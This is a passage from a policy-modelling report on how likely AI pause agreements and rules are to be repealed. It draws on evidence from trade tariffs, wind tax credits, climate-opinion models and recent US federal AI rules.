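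The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pull ahead during the pause. But the leader would restart on schedule and still reach TED-AI first, at month 39.6. If only reaching TED-AI first mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat, and the 18.9-month figure would be meaningless.

### Constant and rising breakdown risk

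A constant hazard and Gan's example give very different forecasts for the same pause. Under a constant hazard with a ten-year half-life, the agreement has a 90% chance of reaching month 18.9, and its chance of surviving another year is then the same as it was on the first day. In Gan's example, the incentives to keep the agreement run out during the second year.

A modeller who estimated the repeal rate from experience would be slow to notice. Eighteen months without a breakdown would normally lower the estimate, and in the example it would fall just as cooperation was about to stop being worthwhile. The capability gap, the most visible sign of which country is ahead, would give no warning either, because it would not have changed. Gan's model implies that the catch-up time and the cost of monitoring are better indicators.

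The direction of the trend depends on whether verification improves faster than compute grows. Lifland expects better verification to help lower the hazard of a Plan A agreement over time, whereas Gan holds the cost of monitoring fixed while compute grows. Both views fit the same equation because the shortest workable window is proportional to the monitoring cost. At month 24 the catch-up time is 5.74 months, so monitoring would have to be 17% cheaper than at the start for the agreement to last that long. To reach month 31.8, when the catch-up time is 4.2 months, it would have to be 39% cheaper. These are not large improvements for a technology that governments would be developing intensively, but much larger ones would be needed if the follower had more compute of its own.

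A simulation should let the date of collapse vary instead of fixing it at month 18.9. An open race is also a stable outcome of Gan's game at every earlier date, so mistrust or a change of government could end an agreement while cooperation was still worthwhile. The agreement might also last longer, since governments do not always act on the incentives in the model. And if both countries expected the agreement to end in month 18.9, they would value it less in month 10, which could bring the end forward.

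A monthly simulation can make the repeal rate depend on the response window. In this illustration, the rate is 0.58% a month (a ten-year half-life) while the window is longer than 6.89 months, and ten times as high once it is shorter. The tenfold increase is a guess. Compared with a constant rate of 0.58%, it lowers the chance that the pause lasts all 36 months from 81% to 33%. With growing compute and a return to full-speed research whenever the pause ends, the expected risk of a catastrophe rises from 19% to 25%.

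The timing of the failures matters less here than their number. If every agreement collapsed in month 18.9, the risk would be 38%. If agreements broke down at a constant rate that gave the 36-month pause the same average length, the risk would be 41%. The two figures are close because, with compute growing, the risk falls almost linearly over the first 18 months of a pause. Under Gan's assumptions, a late breakdown is also safer than an early one, despite the larger overhang, because labs have had longer to do safety research. If the hazard rose steeply with the speed of development, as Davidson fears, a breakdown rate that increased over time would concentrate the failures in the months when they did the most harm.

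## Trade and subsidy policies that might be withdrawn

In every pause simulated so far, a repeal affects developers only from the day it happens. Real firms that invest years ahead also respond to the chance that a policy will end. Trade and energy policy have much longer records than AI policy, and economists have measured this anticipation effect in both. The most closely studied case is a reversal that firms feared but that never happened.

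### China's yearly tariff renewal

In 1980 the United States gave China normal trade status, which let in Chinese goods at the low tariffs most countries pay. The status lasted one year at a time. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress voted every year on whether to revoke it, and the House passed the bill three times, but China never lost the status. Losing it would have returned US tariffs on Chinese goods to a schedule from 1930. In 2000, that would have raised the average tariff from 4% to 31%. The threat receded when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and its status became permanent.

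Chinese exports to the United States then grew very fast, although the tariffs had barely changed. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) attributes over a third of the growth between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the threat. In its model, a Chinese firm pays a one-time, unrecoverable cost to enter the US market. Each year the firm survives with probability β, and US policy changes with probability γ. If policy changes, the tariff jumps to the high level with probability λ and otherwise settles at a low one. Both outcomes are permanent, so of the model's three policy states, only the one before the change is uncertain.

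A firm enters if its production cost is below some cutoff. The threat multiplies that cutoff by

U = [(1 + uω)/(1 + u)]^(1/(σ−1)), with u = γλβ/(1 − β)

Here ω is the share of its profit that a firm would keep under the high tariff, u is the weight the firm puts on that outcome, and σ, which Handley and Limão set to 3, measures how strongly buyers react to prices. At the average tariffs of 2000, ω is (1.31/1.04)^−3, or about 0.5. Handley and Limão estimate the yearly chance of losing normal status, γλ, at 0.13 and use a survival rate of 0.85, which gives u = 0.74 and U = 0.89. By this hand calculation, a firm needed costs 11% lower to export than it would have under a secure 4% tariff. Given the paper's spread of firm costs, this would keep out about 41% of potential exporters, before allowing for the effect on US prices.

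The chance of a tariff cut does not affect entry in this model. A firm can enter as easily after a cut as before it, so only the possibility of bad news gives it a reason to wait.

Handley and Limão estimate that removing the threat of higher tariffs raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38%, and benefited American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. Exports grew faster in industries where the threatened tariff increase was larger, but only in those where entering the market had a substantial one-time cost. The pattern held after the economists accounted for changes in American demand and Chinese supply. A model that applied only the tariff in force would have missed the effect, because the threatened increase never took place.

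### Inferring the risk that exporters perceived

Handley and Limão estimate a single risk for the years before 2001, while *Trade-Policy Dynamics* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2021) lets the risk change every year. Its model has two states, normal and high tariffs, like the two-state chain at the start of this reference, but its transition rates change over time. New exporters start small and grow over several years, so trade responds slowly to a change in policy. In the US data, the long-run response to tariffs is almost four times the short-run response, and 90% of the adjustment can take as long as 20 years.

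To infer what exporters believed, the economists compared goods that faced a large tariff increase if China lost its status with goods that faced a small one. They measured how far imports of the first group lagged behind in each year. They then chose the yearly probabilities that made simulated exporters reproduce the lag.

The perceived chance that China would lose normal trade status is estimated at 72% in 1980 and 81% in 1981. It fell quickly from the mid-1980s, to below 8% by 1993. It changed little when China joined the WTO, rising from 5.3% in 2000 to 6.3% in 2002. In simulations with the estimated risk, trade had completed only about a third of its adjustment to the 1980 tariff cut by 1985, compared with about 90% without any perceived risk.

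This account differs from Handley and Limão's on when the anticipation effect mattered. The goods with the most to lose from a revocation were also the ones whose tariffs had fallen most in 1980, so their rapid growth after 2001 could be a late response to that cut and to the growing confidence of the following years. The finding that growth came in industries with high entry costs does not show which account is right, because slow adjustment would probably be strongest there too. *Trade Policy Dynamics*, the version published in 2025, adds evidence that American industries more exposed to the 1980 reform lost workers steadily from then on, with no acceleration around 2001. The longer record favors the later estimates, although in both accounts a threat that was never carried out reduced trade.

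A third method uses the timing of imports within the year. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) finds that trade rose before each yearly decision, as importers built up stocks, and fell after renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change. The paper estimates the average chance of non-renewal at only 3.2% a year. The table compares the estimates and adds the chance, calculated by hand for this report, that the status would last ten years if the yearly risk stayed constant.

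| Method | Perceived chance of losing status | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, one constant risk for 1980–2000 | Almost 25% a year | 6% |
| Handley and Limão, export growth from 2000 to 2005 | 13% a year | 25% |
| *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, yearly risks, value for 2000 | 5.3% a year | 58% |
| *Taking Stock*, imports around each renewal | 3.2% a year | 72% |

These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, even though they all describe one policy with detailed trade data and a known fallback tariff. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how the risk changes over time and how quickly firms adjust. When Alessandria and colleagues removed the slow growth of new exporters from their model, they could match the data only by treating the loss of status as certain in 1980 and 1981.

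Perceived risk also fell faster than experience alone would justify. In *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, Alessandria and colleagues compare their estimates with the beliefs of an observer who initially puts the risk at 72% and updates after each year without a revocation. Even an observer with little confidence in that starting estimate would have put the risk at about 16% in 1993, roughly twice the estimate from the trade data. Exporters were probably also responding to news, such as China's 1986 application to join the body that became the WTO.

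### A trade war that firms expected to end

In *Trade war and peace*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to a policy that tightened. They model US tariffs on China with three states: normal, trade war and the old high schedule. They find no rise before 2018 in the perceived chance of a trade war, even though Donald Trump had campaigned on raising tariffs. Imports of the goods he later targeted did not move differently from other imports in the three years before 2018.

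Once the tariffs were in place, firms at first put the yearly chance of a return to normal at more than 70%. By 2023, after President Biden had kept the tariffs, they put it at 21%. If these rates stayed constant, the trade war would last another 1.4 years on average at the first rate and 4.8 years at the second. The average tariff that firms expected over the long run therefore fell by 5.3 percentage points under Trump, who raised tariffs, and rose by 4.6 points under Biden, who largely maintained them. The fall under Trump also reflects a lower chance that China would face the old high schedule, which set higher tariffs on most goods than the trade war did.

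As this case shows, a model of AI governance should allow for firms that ignore a reversal promised by a leading candidate, and for firms that still treat a strict rule as temporary years after it takes effect.

### Tax credits that drift and tax credits that jump

Uncertainty made Chinese exporters wait, but it can also lead firms to invest sooner. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares two models of an unpredictable tax policy. In the first, the policy follows geometric Brownian motion, changing continuously by random percentages, and more uncertainty delays investment. In the second, the policy stays at one level until it jumps to another. The likelihood of a switch reduces the gain from waiting, so firms can invest sooner as uncertainty grows.

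An example with made-up numbers shows why the form of randomness changes the sign of the effect. A firm can build one project whenever it chooses. The project is worth V if built today, V grows by 5% a year, and the firm discounts future money at 10%. Building costs 100, and a tax credit pays 30 of that.

If the credit is permanent, waiting a year saves the firm 10% interest on the remaining cost of 70, or 7. Waiting also loses the firm 5% of the project's value V, because V's growth rate is 5 percentage points below the discount rate. The two amounts are equal at V = 140, so the firm builds when V reaches 140.

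Now suppose there is a 25% yearly chance that the government abolishes the credit for good. Without a credit the firm would wait until V = 200, and its right to build is worth V²/400 before then. Waiting now also risks the difference between building today and being left with that right:

0.05V + 0.25 × (V − 70 − V²/400) = 7

The solution is V = 104. Because the credit might be withdrawn, the firm builds almost six years earlier than it would if the credit were permanent.

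If the cost after the credit instead drifts at random, by about 20% a year with no trend, the standard formula for such problems puts the threshold at 2.64 times the current cost, or 185. A firm that waits can build if the cost falls and hold off if it rises. In the jump model, by contrast, a firm that already has the credit can't expect anything better, so waiting only exposes it to a loss.

| Situation of the firm | Value at which it builds |
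|---|---|
| Permanent credit | 140 |
| Cost after the credit drifts at random | 185 |
| Credit in force, 25% yearly chance of abolition | 104 |
| No credit and no prospect of one | 200 |
| No credit, 25% yearly chance of a permanent one | 350 |

Jumps don't always hasten investment. In the last row, a firm without the credit delays investing much longer if it expects the credit to arrive. Part of the effect in the jump model comes from the direction of the expected change rather than from uncertainty. *Taking Stock* separates the two for Chinese trade and finds that the expected tariff increase caused all of the stockpiling, while uncertainty reduced it.

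In Handley and Limão's model, tariffs also jump between states, but the threat of a higher tariff makes exporters wait. A firm that builds while a tax credit is in force keeps the benefit after the credit ends, whereas a firm that enters a foreign market must pay whatever tariff applies later. The response to a possible reversal therefore depends on whether investing early lets a firm keep the current rules. An AI law would give developers a reason to build before it passed if it exempted existing data centers, and a reason to hold back if it covered old and new ones alike.

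### Wind power and the production tax credit

The US production tax credit for wind power is a good test because Congress has repeatedly let it lapse and then restored it. Since 1992 it has paid operators a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour they generate during a wind farm's first ten years. Congress always gave it an end date, and RMI, an energy research organization, reports that developers rushed to finish before each expiry and that building dropped clearly around the lapses of 2000, 2002 and 2004.

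The largest swing came a decade later. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2012, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes that year's high level of construction to developers who timed their projects to qualify. The trade publication Recharge gives the totals for 2012 and 2013, and Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth* gives the total for 2014.

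| Year | Status of the credit | New wind capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In force, due to expire in December | 13.2 gigawatts |
| 2013 | Renewed in early January for one year | 1.1 gigawatts |
| 2014 | Lapsed until a retroactive extension in December | 4.9 gigawatts |

Building fell by 92% from 2012 to 2013, though the credit was in force in both years, then rose more than fourfold in 2014, when it had lapsed. A model that only switched the credit on and off would predict equal building in 2012 and 2013 and less in 2014. Developers had rushed to finish their projects in 2012 and had few ready for 2013. The renewed law then covered any project that had started construction by the end of 2013, and Greentech Media reports that a record amount was under construction at the end of that year. Those projects supplied much of the building in 2014. According to EIA, the extension of December 2014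 came too late to add much.

Wind made up 33% of new US generating capacity from 2007 to 2013 but only 7% in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2014), so weak demand for power plants in general doesn't explain the collapse in new wind capacity.

The direction of these swings fits the jump model. Their size reflects the expiry date written into the law, which a constant transition rate leaves out. A constant rate gives developers the same incentive to hurry every month, while a known deadline concentrates that incentive in the last months. Hamilton's objection to fixed dates applies only partly, because developers knew when the credit would expire but not whether Congress would renew it. A simulation can represent this with a repeal hazard that is close to zero for most of a law's life and high in the month it expires.

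Developers added an average of 6.4 gigawatts a year from 2012 to 2014. It is unclear how much the uncertainty about the credit raised or lowered total construction, because there is no data on what they would have built under a permanent credit.

In the most recent phase-out, wind and solar developers again rushed to start construction, this time before a deadline of July 4, 2026, after President Trump signed a law in July 2025 that cut off the credits. Days before the deadline, Groom (2026) reported in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* that solar developers had secured subsidies for enough projects to nearly double existing capacity. Wind turbine orders between April and June were the highest in three years, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026). The rules for qualifying were unsettled, as a court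 threw out the tax authority's guidance less than a month before the deadline (Acharya 2026, *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*).

A year after the law passed, Canary Media's *Trump's 'big, beautiful' law was supposed to kill clean energy* judged that renewables had coped well. This may not mean that the credits no longer matter, since building was also strong just before the 2013 collapse.

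### How an expected regime changes the present one

Prices, like firms' investment, respond to a possible change of regime. The Taylor principle holds that a central bank keeps inflation under control if it raises interest rates by more than one point for each point of inflation. *Generalizing the Taylor Principle* (Davig and Leeper, 2007) models a central bank that switches at random between a strict rule and a loose one, and people who know the chances of a switch. Inflation can then be stable even under a loose rule that violates the principle, provided that the loose regime is brief or mild enough and people expect the strict one to return.

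The simplest version of their economy has one equation in each regime:

α × inflation now = expected inflation next quarter + real interest rate

where α is the strength of the central bank's response. For illustration, let α be 1.5 under the strict rule and 1.05 under the loose one, and let a one-point rise in the real interest rate fade by 10% a quarter. If each regime were permanent, inflation would rise by 1.67 points under the strict rule and 6.67 under the loose one. With a 5% chance of a switch each quarter, the figures are 1.94 and 5.58. The strict rule now restrains inflation less well, though the central bank follows it exactly as before, because people allow for the chance that it will end.

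An estimate of the strict rule's effect from such data would wrongly attribute to the rule a weakness caused by doubts about its survival. The same problem arises with tariffs in *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, and *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* finds that expected policy changes make the long-run response of trade to tariffs look smaller than it is. Similarly, evidence from an AI rule that developers expected to be short-lived could understate the effect of a lasting rule.

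### Making investment in compute depend on the transition rates

The AI models described earlier either set the growth of compute in advance or, like GATE, let investment respond to expectations but not to the chance that a policy will be repealed. A modeler can include an anticipation effect by calculating what a chip is worth in each policy state and letting purchases depend on that value.

Let a chip earn v_L a year under loose rules and v_S under strict ones. Let d be the yearly rate at which those earnings lose value through wear, obsolescence and discounting. As before, a is the repeal rate and b the enactment rate. A chip that a developer buys under strict rules has an expected value of

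[(d + b) × v_S + a × v_L] / [d × (d + a + b)]

and one bought under loose rules has an expected value of

[(d + a) × v_L + b × v_S] / [d × (d + a + b)]

Each formula is a weighted average of the two earnings, divided by d. When the repeal rate a is 0, the first formula becomes v_S/d, the value under permanent strict rules. A higher repeal rate moves this value toward the value under loose rules.

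The table uses assumed values. A chip earns 1 a year under loose rules and 0.4 under strict ones, and d is 0.4, of which 0.3 is wear and obsolescence. As in GATE, buying faster raises the cost per chip. The last chip bought costs 1 plus twice the ratio of the year's purchases to the existing stock, and the developer buys until that cost equals the chip's expected value.

| Switching rate per year, each way | Purchases under strict rules, share of stock per year | Purchases under loose rules | Stock after four strict years, share of the starting stock |
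|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 30% |
| 0.07 | 10% | 65% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 54% | 69% |
| 1 | 31% | 44% | 105% |

A model that only switches the rules on or off would use the first row whatever the chance of repeal. In the third row, a developer who expected strict rules to last four years on average ends a four-year strict period with 2.3 times as many chips as one who expected them to last forever. The overhang is therefore larger when developers doubt the rules will last. An agreement that companies trust would be less likely to fail and, if Gan's and Davidson's concerns about stored compute are right, less dangerous to lose. Under loose rules, the possibility of stricter ones has the opposite effect, lowering purchases from 75% to 54%.

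These formulas assume that existing chips must follow any later rules. If a future law exempted chips already in use, a chip bought under loose rules would keep its value of v_L/d, and buyers expecting a tighter market for new chips could buy more just before the law was enacted. To capture this, a simulation needs either a separate rule for the months when enactment looks likely or a higher value for chips that would be exempt.

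The model also needs separate rates for the repeals that developers expect and the repeals that the simulation draws. In 1980 Chinese exporters acted as if they would probably lose normal trade status within a year, but the loss never came in the following decades. A model that used one rate for both could not reproduce that episode. When the rates change during a run, a modeler can borrow a simplification from *Trade war and peace*, which assumes that firms expect the current transition rates to last. The modeler can then recalculate the two chip values each month with that month's rates instead of solving for every possible future.

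The size of the response is still a guess for AI. The closest recent evidence concerns the electricity supply. Marketplace names demand from AI data centers as a second cause of the 2026 rush in wind and solar projects, alongside the tax deadline, though the companies racing to meet the deadline were energy developers. Researchers could test the response more directly by comparing chip orders and data center construction starts in the months before and after an expected policy decision. They would also have to include decisions that kept the policy in place, because importers stocked up before every vote on China's trade status, and the status survived each time.

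## Climate models in which public support can build or undo policy

In the trade and energy studies, firms reacted to the chance of repeal, but policy changed for reasons outside the model. In some system-dynamics climate models, the strictness of policy rises and falls with public opinion, unemployment or the weather, so a repeal has a cause within the model instead of happening at random.

### The loops around the carbon price

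The best-known example is the model of society and climate in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022). Its policy variable is a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country emits. The price can rise or fall, and below zero it becomes a subsidy.

The model divides the population into supporters of climate policy, opponents and neutral people. The sizes of these groups determine how the carbon price changes each year. A parameter called status quo bias sets how large a majority must be before the government acts. It applies equally to increases and decreases in the price, so a government that is slow to adopt a policy is also slow to repeal it.

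Several loops connect opinion, policy and climate:

- **Social conformity.** People drift toward the opinions common around them. If supporters and opponents rarely meet, both groups persist.
- **The signal of a law.** A new law shows people what their society approves of, which can win over more supporters.
- **Political interests.** A policy can create industries that defend it, as wind companies did in Texas. It can also provoke established companies to fight further steps. The parameter for this loop can take either sign.
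- **Technology cost.** Clean technology gets cheaper as companies build more of it, so the same carbon price cuts emissions further. Many estimates put the fall in cost at 2–20% for each doubling of capacity.
- **Perceived weather.** Unusual warmth can persuade people that the climate is changing.

Support can stall through the weather loop. If people compare this year only with the past eight years, they get used to warming and sometimes experience a normal year as a cold one. Opponents who give more weight to evidence for their own side then become more certain of their view. If opponents came to outnumber supporters by enough to overcome status quo bias, the carbon price would fall. Emissions would not return at once to their old path, because in this model the cuts from past policy fade gradually.

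If too few people initially support climate policy, there is no carbon price to start bringing technology costs down. Frances Moore, the lead author, told UC Davis that a small change in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes set off a cascade of feedbacks.

### One hundred thousand runs

Moore and colleagues first ran the opinion and policy parts of the model 20,000 times from 2013, giving more weight to parameter values whose results came close to actual survey and carbon price data from nine rich countries through 2020. They set two more parameters using Sweden, where a carbon price had cut emissions by an estimated 12.5% by 2005. They then ran the full model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100, drawing values for 22 parameters in each run, and sorted the runs into five groups of similar paths.

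| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | Path of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Rises over the 2020s and 2030s |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Rises rapidly in the 2020s |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Same as the modal path, but clean technology improves little |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Rises gradually after 2040 |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Little policy until after 2080 |

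Without climate policy, warming would reach 3.9 °C above the 1880–1910 average. The "technical challenges" runs end 0.7 °C warmer than the modal runs under the same carbon price, so a forecast of policy alone would miss much of the difference in warming.

Most of the spread in emissions and in the 2030 carbon price comes from parameters for how strongly people influence one another, how readily governments respond to opinion, how people perceive the weather, and how well clean technology works. Personal choices such as installing solar panels matter much less.

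Although the carbon price can fall, Moore and colleagues do not report how often it fell for long periods within a run. They describe the average path of each of five groups of runs, and policy eventually tightens in all five. These averages can hide reversals, since the price could fall for a decade in one run while its group's average rose. Long reversals are probably uncommon, though, since 98% of runs end more than half a degree cooler than a world without climate policy. Past policy changes can make a government more or less responsive through the political-interest loop during a run, but the strength of that loop and the other parameters stay fixed. Moore and colleagues note that more complex behavior could emerge if parameters drifted over time, for example because political institutions were reformed, and that they did not explore this.

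### Elections as a cause of repeal

*Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) simulates an economy of individual companies in which a Green party adopts strong climate policy and a Brown party cancels all of it. It compares three cases: the Green party always governs, a coin toss picks the government every four years, or the Green party's chance of winning depends on unemployment and warming.

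The table shows warming by 2100 under a high carbon tax. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the warming avoided, measured from the 4.8 °C the model reaches with no policy, as a share of what a permanent tax would avoid.

| Who governs | Warming | Share of the permanent tax's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Green party always | 1.8 °C | 100% |
| Coin toss every four years | About 3 °C | 60% |
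| Voters respond to unemployment and warming | 3.5 °C | 43% |

The coin toss halves the time under the tax and also does lasting damage. When the Brown party takes over, the economy recovers from the tax, energy demand jumps, and the electricity company builds fossil-fuel plants that can run for 60 years. This would count as overhang in a model of AI rules, although here the repeal itself causes the building.

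In the third case, the tax also helps cause its own repeal. It raises unemployment to 17.6% in 2024–2028, compared with 4.4% without climate policy, and voters punish the party in power. In one run, the Green party's chance of winning the next election falls to 30%. Over the century, the party governs less than half the time.

Paying the tax revenue to companies as a wage subsidy removes most of the punishment by voters. Warming is then about 3 °C whether election results are random or depend on the economy, so the remaining damage comes from interruptions to the policy.

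Another policy combines a carbon tax on heavy industry with a ban on new fossil-fuel plants that takes effect 16 years after the government announces it. With the Green party always in power, this package limits warming about as well as the high carbon tax, so a model with fixed governance would show little difference between them. With elections, the package does better because the electricity company builds clean plants to prepare for the ban, and those plants remain after a change of government.

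Di Benedetto and colleagues ran each case only 50 times and present the results as a study of how the system behaves, not as exact predictions. They also acknowledge that real governments can rarely undo a predecessor's policy completely and at once.

### Policy that tips once and policy that tips back

Economists who study fossil-fuel investment often treat the arrival of climate policy as a single event. In van der Ploeg and Rezai (2020), *The risk of policy tipping and stranded carbon assets*, investors do not know when climate policy will arrive or how strict it will be, and the value of oil fields and equipment changes abruptly when they find out. An earlier version with the same title (2019) applies this reasoning to a government that drops its plans, which immediately raises the value of fossil-fuel companies and their spending on exploration. This approach is useful for measuring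 the effect of one surprise, but it is less suited to a policy that comes and goes, because uncertainty ends once the surprise has happened.

*Policy transition risk, carbon premiums, and asset prices* (Hambel and van der Ploeg, 2025) compares irreversible and reversible carbon pricing. Its basic model has a 4% chance a year of moving from no carbon price to a strict one, with no way back. The extended model has three states (no price, a moderate price and a strict price), and policy can move between them in either direction.

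In the extended model, policy switches at random, but the chance of each switch depends on the rest of the model. Stricter policy becomes more likely as the planet warms. Companies with fossil-fuel assets lobby against it and clean companies lobby for it, so a shift toward clean capital makes a return to no carbon price less likely. In one run, policy becomes strict in 2029, moderate in 2044 and absent in 2051, then strict again in 2062.

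In versions without climate disasters or tipping points, the average carbon price in 2050 is $99 a tonne in the model where policy can only tighten and $43 in the model where it can reverse, counting runs with no carbon price as zero. By 2100 the averages are closer, at $190 and $181. In the one-way model, 94% of runs have a strict policy by then, compared with about 30% in the full reversible model.

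The energy transition still follows a similar average path in both, because Hambel and van der Ploeg calibrated both to the warming results of Moore and colleagues. A model can therefore match a plausible range of warming without showing whether or why policy reverses. The same would be true of two AI models with similar milestone dates. Hambel and van der Ploeg also concede that some of their formulas may seem ad hoc.

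### Temporary and permanent rollback in the United States

Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has rolled back much of US climate policy. The rollback could slow US decarbonization by more than half over 15 years, according to a projection by the research firm Rhodium Group reported in Semafor's *Trump’s climate rollbacks to sharply slow US emissions cuts* (2025). In the worst case, according to AFP's *Study warns US emissions progress may flatline* (2025), emissions stay just under 4.9 billion tonnes a year from 2030 to 2040. That decade begins after the current presidential term ends, so the flat path leaves little room for a later government to restore the old policies.

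The effect on global temperature looks much smaller. Semafor's *Trump’s long-term impact on global warming limited, reports suggest* (2025) reports that Rhodium Group and the UN Environment Programme both expect about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, partly because cheap renewable energy and other countries' policies offset the rollback. In November 2024, before the rollback began, the research project Climate Action Tracker estimated that it could add around 0.04 °C by 2100. Bill Hare, whose institute helps run the project, told GPS Daily that the damage was "probably recoverable" if it stayed within the United States and lasted four to five years.

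A year later, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) raised its estimate of warming under governments' pledges from 2.1 °C to 2.2 °C. Its estimate under current policies fell from 2.7 °C to 2.6 °C, mostly because of a change in method.

The estimates are much higher if other countries follow the US. *US economy to gain from pivot back to fossil fuels* (The Star, 2025) describes a Bloomberg Economics model in which a lasting US exit leads other countries to abandon green policies too, making global emissions about 75% higher than if every country had continued with renewables. Robbie Orvis of the think tank Energy Innovation objected that the model's assumptions don't match real life. In the model by Moore and colleagues, the rest of the world similarly follows the rich countries' emissions cuts after a delay.

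These figures come from different models, so comparing them can't show how much of the damage depends on how long the rollback lasts. A calculation made for this report, using assumed numbers, isolates the effect of duration. Suppose emissions would have fallen by 0.2 billion tonnes every year, but a rollback stops the decline.

| Rollback | Extra emissions over 15 years |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 22.5 billion tonnes |
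| Four years, then the old pace resumes | 10.4 billion tonnes |
| Four years, then twice the old pace until emissions are back on the original path | 3.2 billion tonnes |

The four-year rollback covers about a quarter of the period but causes 46% of the extra emissions, because emissions stay 0.8 billion tonnes a year higher after it ends. If the next government catches up, the share falls to 14%. A model that only switched the policy back on would therefore also need to assume whether the restored policy makes up for the delay.

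Restoring the policy may also be harder than repealing it. *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0* argues that later governments could reverse most of the changes from Trump's first term, whereas the second term has targeted the legal and scientific foundations of US climate policy. In a switching model, a repeal that removed those foundations would lower the enactment rate as well as loosen the rules.

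### What a feedback model of AI rules would need

*Agreements Have a Clock* contains part of such a model because it gives a reason for its pause to end, but it leaves out public opinion. The climate models suggest what a fuller version would include.

| Climate model | AI equivalent | What a modeller would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived weather | Accidents and misuse | How much an incident raises support for rules, and for how long |
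| Unemployment from a carbon tax | Lost growth, or a lead lost to a rival country | How quickly these costs reduce support |
| Cost of clean technology | Cost of safety testing and verification | Whether compliance gets cheaper with practice |
| Political interests | Auditors and regulators on one side, restricted developers on the other | Which side grows faster under strict rules |
| Delay before other countries follow | Other governments copying a rule or its repeal | The length of the delay |

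Voters who lose jobs to AI might want stricter rules, while voters who expect AI to raise their incomes might want looser ones. False stories could also distort public opinion about AI. *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* studies this effect for climate change.

Two equations, with numbers chosen for this report, are enough to produce a repeal without any random draws. Let g be strictness, from 0 to 1, and let s be net public support for stricter rules:

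dg/dt = s

ds/dt = 0.3 × (1 − g) − 0.3 × g − k × s

Rules tighten while support is positive and loosen while it is negative. Incidents raise support, mostly when rules are loose, and economic costs lower it, mostly when rules are strict. The last term makes the effect of past incidents and costs on support fade at rate k.

Suppose there are no rules at first, the public is neutral, and k is 0.2, so half of any change in support fades in 3.5 years. Strictness climbs to 0.83 in year 4, falls to 0.28 in year 8, and then swings less and less widely around 0.5. Support built up during the loose years keeps tightening the rules after incidents have become rare, until the costs of the rules turn the public against them. If k is 1.6 instead, half of any change in support fades in five months, so support follows current conditions closely and strictness rises to 0.5 without falling. In the small model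 used earlier, where progress runs at 1 − 0.75g, the 8-unit milestone arrives after 12.6 years in the first case and 11.2 in the second.

When repeal depends on public support, a modeller can ask what would prevent it. Cheaper compliance, for example, would reduce the economic term, which a model with a random repeal rate lacks. But the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured for AI, such as k, which here determines whether a repeal happens at all.

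More data might not settle the matter quickly. Moore and colleagues had eight years of opinion surveys and carbon prices, but could learn little from them about the parameters that govern how policy responds to opinion, beyond some evidence of status quo bias. Averaging prices across nine countries also hides a repeal in one country if the others raise their prices. An AI modeller would need repeated surveys and a measure of how strict each country's rules were in the same years, preferably including some years in which rules loosened.

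Public opinion may also move too slowly to matter during a short takeoff. With k at 0.2, strictness reaches only 0.27 after 1.5 years, and a takeoff that would last 1.5 years at full speed takes less than two months longer. Feedback through public opinion is better suited to the years before a takeoff, or to a slowdown planned to last a decade.

A modeller can combine the two-state chain with the opinion loop by keeping the chain's random switches and letting the repeal rate rise as support falls, much as Hambel and van der Ploeg let theirs depend on temperature and lobbying. Incidents can still arrive at random, and elections can set when a fall in support is most likely to lead to repeal. The combined model needs one more uncertain number than the opinion loop, the sensitivity of the repeal rate to support. Setting that sensitivity to zero gives the simple chain again, so the modeller can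 check how much the feedback changes the results.

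## Estimating how often AI rules are reversed

Modelers need data on real repeals to estimate the repeal rate in simulations with random repeals and to check the results of simulations driven by public opinion. The US federal government has now tightened and loosened its AI rules often enough to provide a short record.

### The federal record since 2023

The first case is Executive Order 14110, which required developers of high-risk AI systems to share safety test results with the government. According to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), it lasted 448 days, from October 30, 2023, until President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025. Three days before the revocation, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025) noted in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* that Trump had pledged during his campaign to revoke the order.

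The end of the AI Diffusion Rule is harder to date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later.

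The status of the rules was unclear to exporters. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said she would advise companies to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

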